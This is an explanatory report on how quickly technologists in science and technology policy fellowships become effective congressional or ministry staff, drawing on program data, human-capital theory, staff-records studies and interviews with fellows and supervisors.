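# How Quickly Technologists Become Effective Policy Staff

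## The programs, the jobs and what "effective" means

A science or technology policy fellowship places a person with technical training in a public body for a fixed term, usually one or two years. An outside organization often pays the salary. The host may be a legislator's office, a parliamentary committee, a ministry or an agency. Most fellows are technologists (scientists, engineers, programmers and data specialists) with little or no previous policy experience. They join the policy staff, the people who prepare, advise on, negotiate or oversee public decisions.

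The United States has run such programs since 1973, and other countries have built their own. They are worth the effort only if someone who understands reactors or neural networks can learn quickly enough how a bill or a ministry works. Their success depends on how much of the person's skill carries over, how long the learning takes, and whether the person stays once useful. This matters now for AI governance institutions, meaning public bodies that test, regulate or advise on AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the EU AI Office. They need technical staff, and they have little time to train them if AI able to do most intellectual work arrives within a few years.

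### The programs and their size

The oldest program is the Science and Technology Policy Fellowships, run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). It began with seven fellows in congressional offices and later spread to federal agencies. AAAS's *Program History* reports 281 fellows in the 2024–25 class and 4,645 alumni. Fellows have either a doctorate or a master's degree in engineering plus long experience.

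Other programs followed slowly. The US ocean agency, NOAA, started the Knauss marine policy fellowship in 1979, and California set up the first state-level fellowship in 2009. The number of programs has grown quickly since then. *Training researchers to engage in policy in the United States* (Akerlof, Schenk and colleagues, 2025) counted 174 American programs in 2024, 57 percent of them at state level. That total includes student clubs and university certificates, so considerably fewer programs place people in government.

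TechCongress, a nonprofit founded to bring technology specialists to Congress, has placed more than 130 fellows there. Its *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists 15 fellows in House and Senate offices in the 2026 cohort, the sixteenth. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. In Britain, the research councils pay for academics to spend a year or more working with a government department. Government digital services, such as the UK's Government Digital Service (2011) and the US Digital Service (2014), are a different kind of program. Their software, design and data specialists build or repair public services, often on short terms.

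Cuts in 2025 badly weakened the American federal programs. The new administration froze hiring across the government in January, and about 154,000 people, 7 percent of the federal workforce, then left through a deferred-resignation offer, according to Eos' *State of the Science Federal Workforce* (2026). In February it began firing probationary employees. The American Institute of Physics' *Week of Feb 17, 2025* (2025) reported around 1,200 dismissals at the National Institutes of Health and more than 1,000 at the Department of Energy. Probation generally lasts a year or two from the start of a job, so the firings fell on the people agencies had hired most recently, including former fellows. An executive order also ended the Presidential Management Fellows program, for decades a main route into the civil service for people with graduate degrees. Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed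 after Trump killed the federal fellows* (2025) reported that hundreds of those fellows had been dismissed or were on leave.

AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2025) gives 148 fellows for the next class, 2025–26, of whom 102 went to the executive branch and 38 to Congress. Six of the 38 belong to a special AI cohort. If AAAS counted both classes the same way, the program shrank by almost half in a year. The timing suggests the cuts were responsible, though AAAS notes that waits for security clearances also affect the count in the early months. AAAS has also begun placing fellows outside government, with six of the 148 in a new pilot at companies, nonprofits and think tanks. Federal placements are continuing, and AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* names fifteen agencies and bureaus for 2026–27, from the standards institute NIST to the State Department.

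### A week in a legislator's office and in a ministry

The standard policy job in Congress is legislative assistant. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) compiled the job's duties from 144 advertisements that congressional offices published over about a decade. A legislative assistant covers one to nine issues for one member, drafts bills and amendments, writes memos, floor statements and talking points, answers constituents' mail, follows legislation, and meets advocacy groups. The ads typically ask for no more than two years of experience in Congress. A Senate legislative director, who runs the team, needs three to eight years.

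A typical week might therefore include a two-page memo on how to vote on an amendment, several letters, six or seven meetings with companies and campaigners who each want something, and questions for the member to ask a hearing witness. Committee staff do more of the work on hearings. They choose the topic, find witnesses and write the background memo. The breadth of the work surprises many technologists. One 2026 TechCongress fellow covers consumer protection with a focus on privacy. Another, in a different House office, covers science, space, cybersecurity, energy, the environment, financial services, trade and education.

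Ministries produce different documents and work at a different pace. In Britain the central document is the submission, a short piece of written advice that asks a minister for a decision. Officials also brief ministers before meetings and draft their letters and answers to parliamentary questions. *A day in the life of a Civil Service fast streamer* describes one day in Alison's first year as a policy adviser on land management in the Welsh Government. A request for a ministerial briefing pack had come in overnight. She checked how the minister likes briefings written, summarized past correspondence with the company the minister was about to meet, and sent the draft to her manager. She made the changes he suggested, and the pack went to the deputy director for formal clearance. In between, she chaired a workshop with a research contractor, prepared for a meeting with lawyers, and passed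 questions from the public to the teams that could answer them.

The people who read this work have little time for it. One former special adviser told the Institute for Government, a British think tank, about receiving 30 to 50 submissions a day.

Ministries also give junior people more discretion than outsiders expect. Page (2006), in *How Policy is Really Made*, drew on interviews with well over a hundred middle-ranking British officials and found that ministers seldom told them precisely what to do. The team reforming the grant to local authorities knew little more than that the system should be "fairer" and easier to understand. Officials asked for a "steer", a loose instruction open to later renegotiation, but could reasonably do so only after a fair amount of work. One official who had never done policy work was assigned to write a set of regulations, and learned how by phoning people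 who had done it before and asking a colleague's uncle, a member of parliament.

### Policy work and delivery work

Building or running a service is delivery work. An engineer on a government payments site has users, a backlog of tasks and tests that pass or fail, and can usually tell within a week whether the service works. Research takes longer, but a scientist still chooses a narrow question, studies it for years and publishes the answer under their own name with all its caveats. Policy staff work to somebody else's deadline on questions they did not choose. They often have an afternoon to produce a usable answer, which someone else signs.

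Julie Lin, a hardware engineer at Microsoft who became a TechCongress fellow in 2022, described the change in an interview on the program's site (TechCongress, 2026). She missed seeing a product through from start to finish. The lack of metrics also bothered her, since as an engineer she was used to having them to judge whether things were moving. She found no onboarding plan like those at large companies, with goals for the first 30, 60 and 90 days. Someone trained her by word of mouth, with little written down.

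The two kinds of work overlap more than job titles suggest. In Public Policy Design's *What do policymakers do all day?* (2022), the head of the policy profession at the UK Department for Work and Pensions argues against the old idea that officials "develop" a policy and others then "deliver" it, and describes the good policy official as an "orchestrator" who brings specialists together. The UK Government Policy Profession's *About us* lists delivery and implementation among the specialisms of its roughly 35,000 members. Some fellows also do work close to that of a digital service, such as the 2026 TechCongress fellow who is helping the House Appropriations Committee improve how it tracks its own proceedings. The distinction still matters for evidence, because an engineer who repairs a benefits website within three months has shown that engineering skill works inside government, but little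 about how soon that engineer could advise a minister on benefits law.

### Three levels of usefulness

Estimates of how long a newcomer needs to become useful range from a few weeks to several years, partly because people mean different things by "useful". It helps to define three levels of usefulness.

- **First responsibility**: the office trusts the newcomer to do some task alone, such as taking a meeting or writing a routine memo.
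- **Net contribution**: the newcomer saves colleagues more time than they spend on helping and correcting.
- **Full stride**: the newcomer works about as well as an experienced colleague in the same post.

Ramp-up time is the time from the first day in the host office to reaching a stated level of effectiveness, so a figure given without that level means very little.

Suppose a machine-learning engineer joins a senator's office. By the second month she meets AI companies on her own and writes up what they want, so the senator would say she was effective within two months. The legislative director, however, counts the hours spent rewriting her memos and explaining which committee handles which question. The hours below are invented and assume four working weeks to a month.

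| Month | Hours a week she saves colleagues | Hours a week they spend on her | Running balance since her first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | −40 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | −60 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | −64 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | −48 |
| 5 | 13 | 4 | −12 |
| 6 | 14 | 4 | +28 |

She reaches first responsibility in month two and net contribution in month four, when the weekly figure turns positive. The office does not recover all the time it has put in until month six. She reaches full stride perhaps after a year, once she has been through one whole round of the annual spending and defense bills and no longer has to ask what happens next. Whether she takes two months or a year to become effective depends on which of these milestones is used.

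How long a newcomer takes to become as effective as their colleagues also depends on how experienced those colleagues are. The British officials in Page's study had been in their posts for 17 months on average when interviewed, and almost half had been there a year or less. Fewer than a third were doing work similar to their previous job. A newcomer can catch up with such colleagues fairly soon. In Germany or Sweden, where Page notes that an official may look after one subject for much of a career, an equally capable newcomer would need longer.

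### Hiring lead time and length of stay

People often confuse two other periods with ramp-up. Hiring lead time runs from the opening of a post or application round to the newcomer's first day. For the AAAS fellowships it is about a year. Applications for 2026–27 opened on 1 September 2025 (Vanderbilt School of Medicine, *STPF Application Is Now Open*, 2025), and the fellowship year starts the following September. A fellow who then needs four months to become a net contributor becomes one around January 2027, sixteen months after the round opened, and has eight months left.

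Length of stay also limits how effective a fellow can become. TechCongress's 2026 fellows arrived in Washington in January, spent three weeks on orientation and interviewed with offices through February and March, which leaves only nine or ten months of their year in the host office. If becoming fully effective takes twelve months, a one-year fellow will get there only if the office hires them afterwards, so the number who stay in government directly affects a program's value.

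### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

Three people handled the Welsh briefing pack before the minister saw it. If the meeting went well, nobody could say how much Alison had contributed, and the public record would name only the minister. In Congress, too, members put their names to the bills, letters and questions that staff write, and a staff member who publicly claims credit is usually making a mistake. Policy staff call the person they serve the principal, and the convention of crediting the principal removes most of the evidence an evaluator would want.

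Results are a poor guide to how effective staff are. Most bills die, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the memo behind them. Lin recalled that even inside Congress it was often unclear why one bill suddenly gained momentum. Vague instructions make results even harder to judge, because a team told to make a grant "fairer" has no agreed target.

The programs have collected little evidence to fill the gap. Akerlof and colleagues found few data on the structure, aims or effects of the American programs, and the leaders of a dozen Virginia programs saw limited scope for evidence-based methods in their own work. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is "little systematic attention to what staff do" in Congress, and its own study relied on job advertisements, which describe what offices hope for in a hire. Measurement is possible with enough effort. Akerlof and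 colleagues describe an experiment at Pennsylvania State University that randomly chose congressional offices to work with researchers, and those offices went on to use more research in their legislation. However, the experiment tested a partnership with outside scientists and does not show how long staff took to become effective.

No fellowship assigns its fellows at random. Programs are highly selective, and in Congress the host offices interview fellows and pick the ones they like. Even if fellows do very well, their record doesn't show how an ordinary engineer would do in the same job, or how a 25-year-old with two years of answering constituents' mail would have done instead. The remaining evidence is indirect: the opinions of fellows and their supervisors, the careers that follow, staff records, and the audits and histories of digital teams. A supervisor's praise after three months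 usually reflects first responsibility, and a job offer at the end of the year suggests that the office expects a net contribution, but neither establishes full stride.

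## Which skills should carry over: theory and congressional staff records

Economists have long studied which skills workers can take from one employer to the next, and their work offers a first guess at what technologists bring to policy work. Because Congress publishes the names and pay of its staff, researchers have also tested whether staff skills transfer and whether experienced staff help members pass laws. Almost none of this research looks at technologists specifically, so applying it to them requires some inference.

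### General and institution-specific skills

The standard theory, from economist Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), distinguishes training that raises a worker's output at many employers from training that raises it only at the present one. A machinist who learned the trade in the army can use it at a steel or aircraft firm, so it is a general skill. Knowing which army forms get a spare part delivered is an institution-specific skill, because it is no use at the steel firm.

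Becker wanted to know who pays for the learning. His answer starts from one equation for the training period, which holds when employers compete for workers:

*P + G = W + C*

*P* is what the newcomer would produce without spending any time on training, and *W* is the wage during training. *C* is the full cost of training, including the newcomer's lost output. *G* is what the employer gains afterwards by paying the trained worker less than the worker produces. If the skill is general, rival employers bid the wage up until it equals the worker's output, so *G* is zero and *W = P − C*. The trainee pays for the training by accepting a lower wage while learning. If the skill is institution-specific, no rival bids for it, so the employer can keep part of the extra output and has a reason to pay for the training. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (Kessler and Lülfesmann, 2002) puts this reason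 at the center of its short restatement of the theory.

The employer collects *G* only while the worker stays, so a one-year fellowship gives the host office little time to benefit from teaching House procedure. A fellow who will leave also has little reason to work hard at learning it. When a sponsor pays the salary, *W* is zero for the office, which benefits as long as the fellow's work is worth more than the time colleagues spend on training. Such an office should teach only what the fellow needs for this year's tasks, unless it hopes to hire the fellow later. Julie Lin's account of word-of-mouth training without an onboarding plan roughly fits this prediction.

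Barron, Berger and Black (1999), in *Replacing General Training with Specific Training*, reviewed evidence that workers seldom pay for on-the-job training through lower starting wages, even where Becker's theory predicts they will. Acemoglu and Pischke, in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, offered one explanation. If labor market frictions keep wages from rising as fast as skill, general skills become specific in effect, and employers can profit from teaching them. So a skill's content alone does not determine whether it is general or specific. Expertise in AI regulation could be useful to hundreds of employers, but if only a handful are hiring, it behaves like an institution-specific skill.

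### Skills that attach to tasks

Later research ties skill to the tasks a person performs, regardless of employer. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, compare a carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker with one who becomes a baker. Both change occupation, but the cabinet maker keeps far more of the old skill.

Gathmann and Schönberg's model describes each occupation by the weight it gives to different tasks. With two tasks, the distance between two occupations is the difference in the weight they give to one of the tasks, and a worker who moves between them keeps a share of task skill equal to one minus that distance. Someone who moves from a job with a weight of 0.75 on analysis to one with a weight of 0.5 keeps 75 percent of their task skill. To test this against wages, Gathmann and Schönberg measured the tasks of German occupations from a survey of 30,000 employees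 and followed more than 100,000 workers through social security records from 1975 to 2001. Displaced workers who found a job with similar tasks lost 12 percent of their wages, while those who had to move to a very distant occupation lost almost three times as much.

The model implies that how much of their skill technologists keep depends heavily on the office they join. As an invented example, suppose a research scientist's job gives analysis a weight of 0.8 and dealing with people 0.2. An agency's technical office might give analysis 0.6, so the scientist would keep 80 percent of the skill. A legislator's office, with its many meetings and letters, might give it 0.3, and the scientist would keep half. An engineer who joins a digital service to repair a website hardly changes tasks. The model also implies that a technologist who spent years persuading executives to fund projects should adapt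 to a legislator's office faster than one who worked alone at a bench.

The model leaves out that old habits can also do harm. The best evidence concerns legislators. *Do Effective State Legislators Become Effective Lawmakers in Congress?* (Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman, 2020) used effectiveness scores from 46 states between 1989 and 2018 and found that highly effective legislators from the more professional state legislatures outperformed their colleagues in Congress. Members from "citizen" legislatures, which meet rarely and have few staff, did worse than members with no state experience, according to Democracy Journal's *Revitalizing Political Leadership*. This is probably because they brought habits from a job that only looked similar. A scientist who has learned never to state a conclusion without its caveats may have the same trouble writing a two-page memo.

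### A dozen skills, sorted

The table sorts twelve skills by these two theories. It is a set of predictions, and the classification of some skills is arguable.

| Skill | Kind | When a technologist has it | Who has a reason to pay for learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a technical paper | General | On arrival | Nobody needs to |
| Statistics | General | On arrival | Nobody needs to |
| Programming | General | On arrival, though few policy posts use it | Nobody needs to |
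| Judging a vendor's technical claim | General | On arrival, within the person's own field | Nobody needs to |
| Managing a project | General | Often on arrival | The technologist |
| Writing a short memo for a busy reader | General | Partly; a new task for many researchers | The technologist |
| Handling meetings with interest groups | Mostly general | Partly; depends on the previous job | The technologist |
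| Law and policy in one field, such as chip exports | In between | After months of work on it | The technologist, if outside jobs use it |
| Running an oversight investigation | In between | After learning on site | Unclear from theory |
| Legislative procedure | Mostly institution-specific | After learning on site | The host office or a sponsor |
| Knowing whom to call | Mostly institution-specific | After learning on site | The host office |
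| Political judgment about what the principal can support | Specific to one office | After learning on site | The host office |

The general skills should bring a technologist to first responsibility quickly, because an office can assign a meeting with an AI company or a summary of a technical report in the first weeks. Becoming fully effective depends far more on the skills in the bottom rows. For example, an engineer can tell on the first day that a vendor's product does not do what the brochure promises, but still has to learn that the vendor employs two thousand people in the member's district and what that means for the member.

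Theory also does not settle the middle rows, because someone who plans a career in lobbying or at a think tank may be willing to learn legislative procedure without help, while someone returning to a laboratory will not.

### Who signs up to learn oversight

In *Expertise acquisition in Congress*, the political scientists Fong, Lowande and Rauh test one of those middle rows, skill at overseeing the executive branch. Congress does this by requesting documents, interviewing witnesses and holding hearings, and the skill might also interest watchdog groups, law firms, journalists and federal agencies. The paper examines whether staff treat it as a general skill or as one useful only in Congress. It counts Congress as a whole as the "firm", so a skill that moves from one member's office to another is still firm-specific.

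The researchers obtained application and attendance records for 2011 to 2021 from three nonprofits that train congressional staff for free: the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), the Levin Center and the Lugar Center. The trainings were seminars of about an hour, on topics such as writing a request letter, and two-day boot camps of about 12 hours. The boot camps had room for 18 to 32 people and sometimes drew more than a hundred applicants. In February 2026, 32 staff members from 27 committees and personal offices attended the 22nd boot camp, according to POGO's *Oversight in Action* (2026). The researchers matched the training records to House and Senate payrolls, which was laborious because neither chamber spells names consistently.

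The test relies on job insecurity. If oversight skill is general, staff who expect to lose their jobs should train more, since the skill will help them find another job. If it is specific to Congress, they should train less, and their employers should be less willing to spare them for training. Staff jobs depend heavily on whether the member stays in office. In the median office of a re-elected member, 68 percent of election-year staff were still working in Congress at the end of the following year. The figure was 30 percent where the member had lost and 39 percent where the member had retired.

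Losing members might differ from winning ones in other ways, so Fong and colleagues also compared staff of incumbents who took between 45 and 55 percent of the vote in 2014, 2016 and 2018. Staff of the narrow losers had about 56 percent higher odds of leaving Congress the next year than staff of the narrow winners, which suggests that the defeat itself causes staff to leave.

Staff attended less training in their member's final term. By a rough count, offices whose member would continue into the next Congress sent 36 percent more people to training than offices in a final term, which means departing offices sent about a quarter fewer. A more careful estimate compares each member's office with itself over time and adjusts for how popular each session was. An average office sent 0.025 people to a session, or one person for every forty sessions, and by this estimate it sent 0.015 fewer in a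 final term, a 60 percent drop. Because the two estimates differ so much, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The other patterns point the same way with less force:

- About two more House staff attended each session during a recess, when an office can more easily spare them, which suggests that the office bears part of the cost. The Senate showed no such effect, and the House result is only marginally significant.
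- The final-term drop appeared smaller when the staffer's own party held the presidency and could offer jobs in federal agencies, where oversight skill is worth something. All four estimates had the expected sign, but only one came near statistical significance.
- Staff who applied for or attended training left Congress at a rate about 30 percent lower than other staff did, and won promotion to policy and senior posts sooner.

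Fong and colleagues concluded from these results that oversight skill is specific to Congress. They also concluded that nonprofits will struggle to spread it by appealing to staff alone, because most of the benefit goes to the member. They suggested that substantive policy expertise may well be general.

Low attendance in the final term might reflect a shortage of time as much as a skill with no outside value. People about to lose their jobs spend their spare hours on interviews, and a departing member has little reason to start an investigation that nobody will finish. Comparing the same member across terms cannot remove influences that appear only in the last one. The finding still matters for fellows, because a one-year placement, like a staffer's final term, has a set end date. Fellows will probably underinvest in the same skills unless conversion to a permanent job looks likely.

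POGO has presented the study as showing that its trainings increase congressional capacity. Fong and colleagues treated whether the training works as a separate question, though their survey around one boot camp gave some evidence that participants learned basic oversight procedure.

### Staff experience and passing laws

If much of what policy staff know is specific to their institution, offices with long-serving staff should get more done. Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues tested this with House data from 1997 to 2013 in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018). They measured members with the Legislative Effectiveness Score, which averages 1 and combines how many bills a member introduced in a two-year Congress, how far the bills got and how important they were. They added up the years each member's legislative staff had served in Congress, then compared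 the same member's scores between Congresses in which their staff had more and less experience.

For the average member, the total made little difference. Five more years of combined staff experience went with a score about 3 percent higher, which could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The gains were concentrated in particular offices:

| Five more years of experience | Change in the member's score |
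|---|---|
| Combined staff, all members | about +3% (not significant) |
| Combined staff, committee chairs | about +14% |
| Combined staff, first-term members | about +11% |
| Most senior legislative staffer, all members | about +17% |
| Most senior legislative staffer, members who chair no committee | about +14% |
| Most senior legislative staffer, committee chairs | about +36% |

Both estimates have wide 95 percent intervals, from just above zero to 21 percent for first-term members and from 5 to 29 percent for the most senior staffer. Spending more on legislative staff or hiring more of them did not raise scores.

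One veteran therefore seems to help an office more than several people with a year or two of experience each. Crosson and colleagues suggest this may be because the job takes a long time to learn and many staff leave Congress before they have learned it. In 2013–14 the longest-serving legislative staffer in an average office had seven years of experience, which no fellow can match. But in an office that already has such a person, the veteran can provide procedural knowledge and contacts while the technologist provides subject expertise. The Senate evidence is thinner but also suggests that experience matters. Ommundsen (2023), in *The Institution's Knowledge*, found that the average experience of a committee's staff predicted the committee's productivity.

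*Puppetmasters or Pawns?* (Kao and Ji, 2025) estimates how much individual House staffers contribute to the bills their offices produce. It uses payroll records from 2016 to 2022 for roughly 15,000 staffers, of whom about 2,800 changed offices. The model treats an office's output in each quarter as the sum of contributions from each staffer and the member, plus an effect of the date. If a staffer moves from office A to office B, and B then produces more bills while A produces fewer, the estimate of that staffer's contribution rises.

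By this method, staff account for about 40 percent of the gap in bills between high- and low-output offices. When a staffer moved, the change in output came in the same quarter and then held steady, and the effect on the old office vanished at once. Most of what these people knew apparently traveled with them across Congress, which supports Fong and colleagues' choice to treat Congress as a single employer. Some of the effect may come from contacts. Kao and Ji note that lobbyists may follow a favorite staffer from office to office with ideas and even finished bills, and their method would count those as the staffer's effect too.

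The movers already knew Congress, where their careers averaged almost four years, so their quick start isn't evidence that newcomers ramp up within three months. They had to learn only a new boss and new colleagues, the last row of the table of skills. If that takes less than three months, a technologist's longer ramp-up must come mainly from learning Congress itself, and a second placement in another office should go much faster than the first.

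Kao and Ji also looked directly for gains from experience. Members with two years of service were about 42 percent more productive than newcomers, but Kao and Ji could not detect any gain for staff. If staff took a long time to become effective, they would produce far more in their third year than in their first, and that ought to show up here. The estimate is imprecise, though, so staff may still have gains somewhat smaller than the members'. The measure is also crude. It counts the bills an office originally co-sponsors, so a bill with no chance of passing counts as much as one that becomes law. Staff may learn to write a bill quickly but need years to learn how to move one through Congress. That would fit Crosson and colleagues' results, which are based on how far members' bills get.

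### Whether better offices simply keep better staff

All of these findings face the same objection. A member who cares about legislation will hire able people, treat them well and push bills hard. Experienced staff and successful bills would then appear together even if experience had no effect.

The objection most weakens Fong and colleagues' finding about career length. People who sign up for optional weekday seminars on oversight probably meant to stay in Congress anyway. When the researchers compared attendees with people who had only applied, they found no evidence that attending lengthened careers. They reply that people who planned to leave would also have wanted the training if the skill were general. That is a fair point, but it makes career length evidence of who wants the skill, not evidence that the skill keeps people in Congress. Their final-term test is stronger because it compares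 each office with itself, which removes any lasting difference between good and bad employers.

Crosson and colleagues use the same kind of comparison and claim that it "fully counters" the objection. That claim is too strong, because the comparison controls for a member's permanent traits but not for anything that changes. A member who turns serious about a health bill in her fourth term may hire a veteran for that reason, and her score would rise partly because she is trying harder. Their result for first-term members doesn't control for permanent traits either, because it compares different freshmen with one another. The 11 percent may only reflect that ambitious freshmen hire veterans while others bring along campaign workers.

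Kao and Ji come closer to an answer. They found that output at the new office did not start climbing before good staff arrived, which it should have if those staff had simply moved to offices on the rise. They also found plenty of evidence that offices choose carefully. Of roughly 10 million possible swaps of legislative staff between offices, only 897 would have left both offices better off, fewer than in any of 100 random reshufflings. So good members do tend to match with good staff, which would inflate a simple correlation.

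Who leaves Congress may also bias these comparisons, but in the opposite direction. Kao and Ji found that a staffer one standard deviation more productive than another spent about five fewer months in Congress. If the most able staff leave early, comparing long-serving staff with newer ones will understate what experience adds.

In 1995 the House stopped its legislative service organizations, groups of members who pooled money for shared staff, from directly using official House resources. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* describes research comparing the leaders of those groups with their colleagues before and after the change. The leaders became less effective on several measures, even after the researchers accounted for party standing and positions of influence. The members did not choose when to lose the staff, so a sudden loss of ambition is unlikely to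 explain the decline. But they lost whole teams, so the research cannot show whether losing experienced staff or simply having fewer staff caused the decline. The result is also hard to reconcile with Crosson and colleagues' finding that staff numbers alone do not matter, unless the shared staff were specialists whom members could not easily replace.

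## Interviews with technologists and their supervisors in Congress

Payroll records track thousands of congressional staff but don't identify the former engineers among them, so learning how technologists fare requires interviewing them and their supervisors. The policy expert David Shorr did this in 2018 for an evaluation of the TechCongress fellowship. The Ford Foundation funded the evaluation, and the program had hosted only 13 fellows by then, according to FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress*.

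Shorr interviewed ten of the 13 fellows: both members of the first class, three from the second and five who were then serving. Shorr asked each fellow the same questions, with room to follow up, and waited until the serving fellows' third month to interview them so that they would have something to report. Shorr also interviewed seven senior staff who had supervised fellows, four Democrats and three Republicans. One had supervised two fellows, so Shorr heard a supervisor's view of eight of the ten.

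The published evaluation describes how fellows make themselves useful when things go reasonably well, but not how often they fail. Shorr writes that the project did not focus on judging performance or "probing for weakness", because the program's success was already evident from its placements and reputation. Suggestions for improving TechCongress went into a separate, confidential report. Shorr usually spoke to the fellow first and used that conversation to prepare for the supervisor's interview. This probably drew out more detail, but it also means the two accounts are not independent.

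### The first two months

Shorr concluded that fellows can take on significant responsibility within two months, provided they pay attention to how their colleagues work. Five accounts support this:

- One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had not updated its privacy protections as the law required.
- Another fellow's closest collaborator left the office after the fellow's first two months, and the fellow did the departed colleague's job until the office found a replacement.
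- A third found that dealings with colleagues became more productive after the first month.
- A senior committee staffer said that after a couple of months their fellow was ready to take his own meetings.
- Another supervisor said that, at best, a fellow is ready to "dive into policy" after a few weeks.

The solo meetings are the clearest case of first responsibility, because a supervisor trusted the fellow with a task. Covering for a departed colleague may reflect a staff shortage as much as the fellow's ability. Catching the agency's lapse probably drew on knowledge the fellow already had. The remark about a few weeks describes a good start in general, not a particular fellow's experience.

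The fellow who took his own meetings told Shorr he thought he had probably created more work than he saved at first, because colleagues spent longer fixing his work than they would have spent doing it themselves. Nobody set out to teach him. Everyone was swamped, so he took on some of their tasks, tried them, and watched how the office worked. Eventually he became "a guy they can trust".

A fellow can reach first responsibility during or soon after the period when they take up more of their colleagues' time than they save. The hypothetical engineer in the first section follows the same path, though nobody has collected data on real hours. Shorr did not ask when fellows began to save their colleagues more time than they took up, so the interviews give no estimate of when this happens.

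Shorr counts the two months from the beginning of the fellowship but does not say whether they include orientation and the weeks fellows spend interviewing with offices. If they do, some fellows earned their first responsibility after only a few weeks in the host office.

Fellows from other programs describe a similar pace. Alyse Huffman worked for the House science committee on a fellowship funded by the American Nuclear Society (ANS) and coordinated by AAAS. ANS (2019) reported that by her seventh week she had her own list of issues, from fusion to geothermal energy. In early March, a week or two later, she took the lead on a subcommittee hearing about energy and water, after interviewing experts to find the right witnesses. The party she worked for had just won the majority, which increased the committee's workload and may have given her responsibility sooner.

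Kirstin Neff, a fellow of the Geological Society of America (GSA), arrived in Washington in September 2016 and was responsible for water policy in a senator's office by December, when a large water bill passed after a 1 a.m. vote. She had an easier start than most because, as she explains in *Dr. Smith Goes to Washington*, many staffers had left to work on election campaigns, which gave her time to learn how the office ran.

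Both accounts come from societies that use them to recruit fellows, so they are likely to be positive. But they name tasks and dates, which are consistent with fellows getting their first responsibility after roughly two to three months.

AAAS's *Expectations of Host Office Mentors* (2026) requires fellows and their supervisors to agree on a written plan of the year's projects within 45 days. It also suggests that they meet for at least half an hour every other week. At that minimum, they would meet for about 13 hours over a year, so most of the learning has to happen outside these meetings.

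### Letters first, bills later

Shorr asked the ten fellows which tools they had used to move an issue forward.

| Tool | Fellows who named it |
|---|---|
| Letters from the member to an agency or company | 7 |
| Staffing hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office | 5 |
| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos and reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Resolutions | 1 |
| Amendments | 1 |
| Commissioning studies | 1 |
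| Finding information quickly | 1 |

Interviewees said letters were fairly easy to learn to write and an efficient way to press an agency or a company. A letter is short, needs no votes, and can go out as soon as the member agrees to sign. Hearings come up regularly on committees, and seven of the ten placements came about because of the member's committee work. Passing a bill depends on other offices and the right committee, and usually takes a long time. The table's order therefore roughly matches how soon a newcomer can finish each kind of task.

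The counts are a poor measure of difficulty, however. Shorr asked about the fellows' most significant initiatives, so the table does not list everything they did. Only three fellows named memos, though nearly every policy aide in Congress writes them. Half the fellows were in their third month, too early for most people to have advanced a bill. Two of them might have worked on bills by December.

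The office matters too. One fellow commissioned many studies from Congress's audit and research agencies, while another mostly tracked down facts for colleagues on deadline. Someone else, who wanted results within the year, wrote amendments to bills that already had a decent chance of passing. Fellows also disagreed about letters. One thought they shamed companies and agencies into acting, but another said an office that really cared about an issue should legislate.

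*A year in the life of a Congressional Science Fellow* (Gorby, 2024) describes Devon Gorby's year covering water and the environment for Senator Martin Heinrich. She worked on five tribal water settlement bills and helped them through committee hearings and markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. She also worked on a bipartisan bill to extend free entry to national parks for fourth graders. One year can be enough to do real work on legislation, especially when some of the bills are under way before the fellow arrives.

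Starting a bill takes longer. Robby Goldman began a two-year fellowship with Senator Mazie Hirono in September 2023. Hirono introduced a wildfire research bill in February 2025, a volcano-warning bill in March and a wildfire resolution in May, all of which he had worked on. She introduced them between the eighteenth and twenty-first months of his fellowship, after a one-year fellow would have left. Goldman writes in *Hazard Mitigation Policy Lessons from My Two-Year Congressional Science Fellowship* that the wildfire bill took half a year from first draft to introduction.

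Work on some bills spans several fellows' terms. ANS's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms* (2026) reports that fellows from 2020 and 2024 worked on the ADVANCE Act, an energy law that Congress passed in June 2024. A 2025 fellow, Mike Woosley, helped reintroduce a nuclear licensing bill that Congress has been considering since 2008.

Interviewees told Shorr that fellows were "hitting stride" or "coming into their own" after about a year. They were answering a question about whether fellowships should last 18 or 24 months, and people seldom say that more time would be useless. Five of the ten fellows had served only a few months and could not speak from experience. Interviewees generally preferred to extend individual fellowships by agreement rather than lengthen all of them.

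The estimate that technologists take a year to become fully effective still fits Gorby's experience of learning the federal budget process over a spending cycle. But it rests on a handful of remarks, which are considerably weaker evidence than there is for when they first take on responsibility.

### Technical knowledge or a sense of what is practical

The people Shorr interviewed disagreed about why fellows were useful, but many pointed to meetings with outsiders. Companies and campaigners constantly visit congressional offices, and a staffer without technical training often cannot tell whether their claims about a product are true. Shorr calls the fellows "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors" in these meetings. Caitlin Keating-Bitonti, a geologist who worked for Senator Tom Udall, similarly warns in *A Geologist's Role in Congress* that people will gloss over or leave out key data when they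 speak to policymakers, and says that scientists are used to asking for it.

During Shorr's evaluation, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress for about ten hours. A fellow who had prepared a member for the hearings thought most of the questioning was weak because offices had nobody on staff who understood the technology. One supervisor compared having a fellow to switching from regular to high-definition television.

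One of the fellows with the most policy experience disagreed. "I'm an activist more than a technologist," this fellow said, and credited their success to an advocate's habit of thinking strategically and breaking problems into small pieces. On this view, an engineer knows far more than an office can use, and that knowledge is useless without a sense of what Congress can do.

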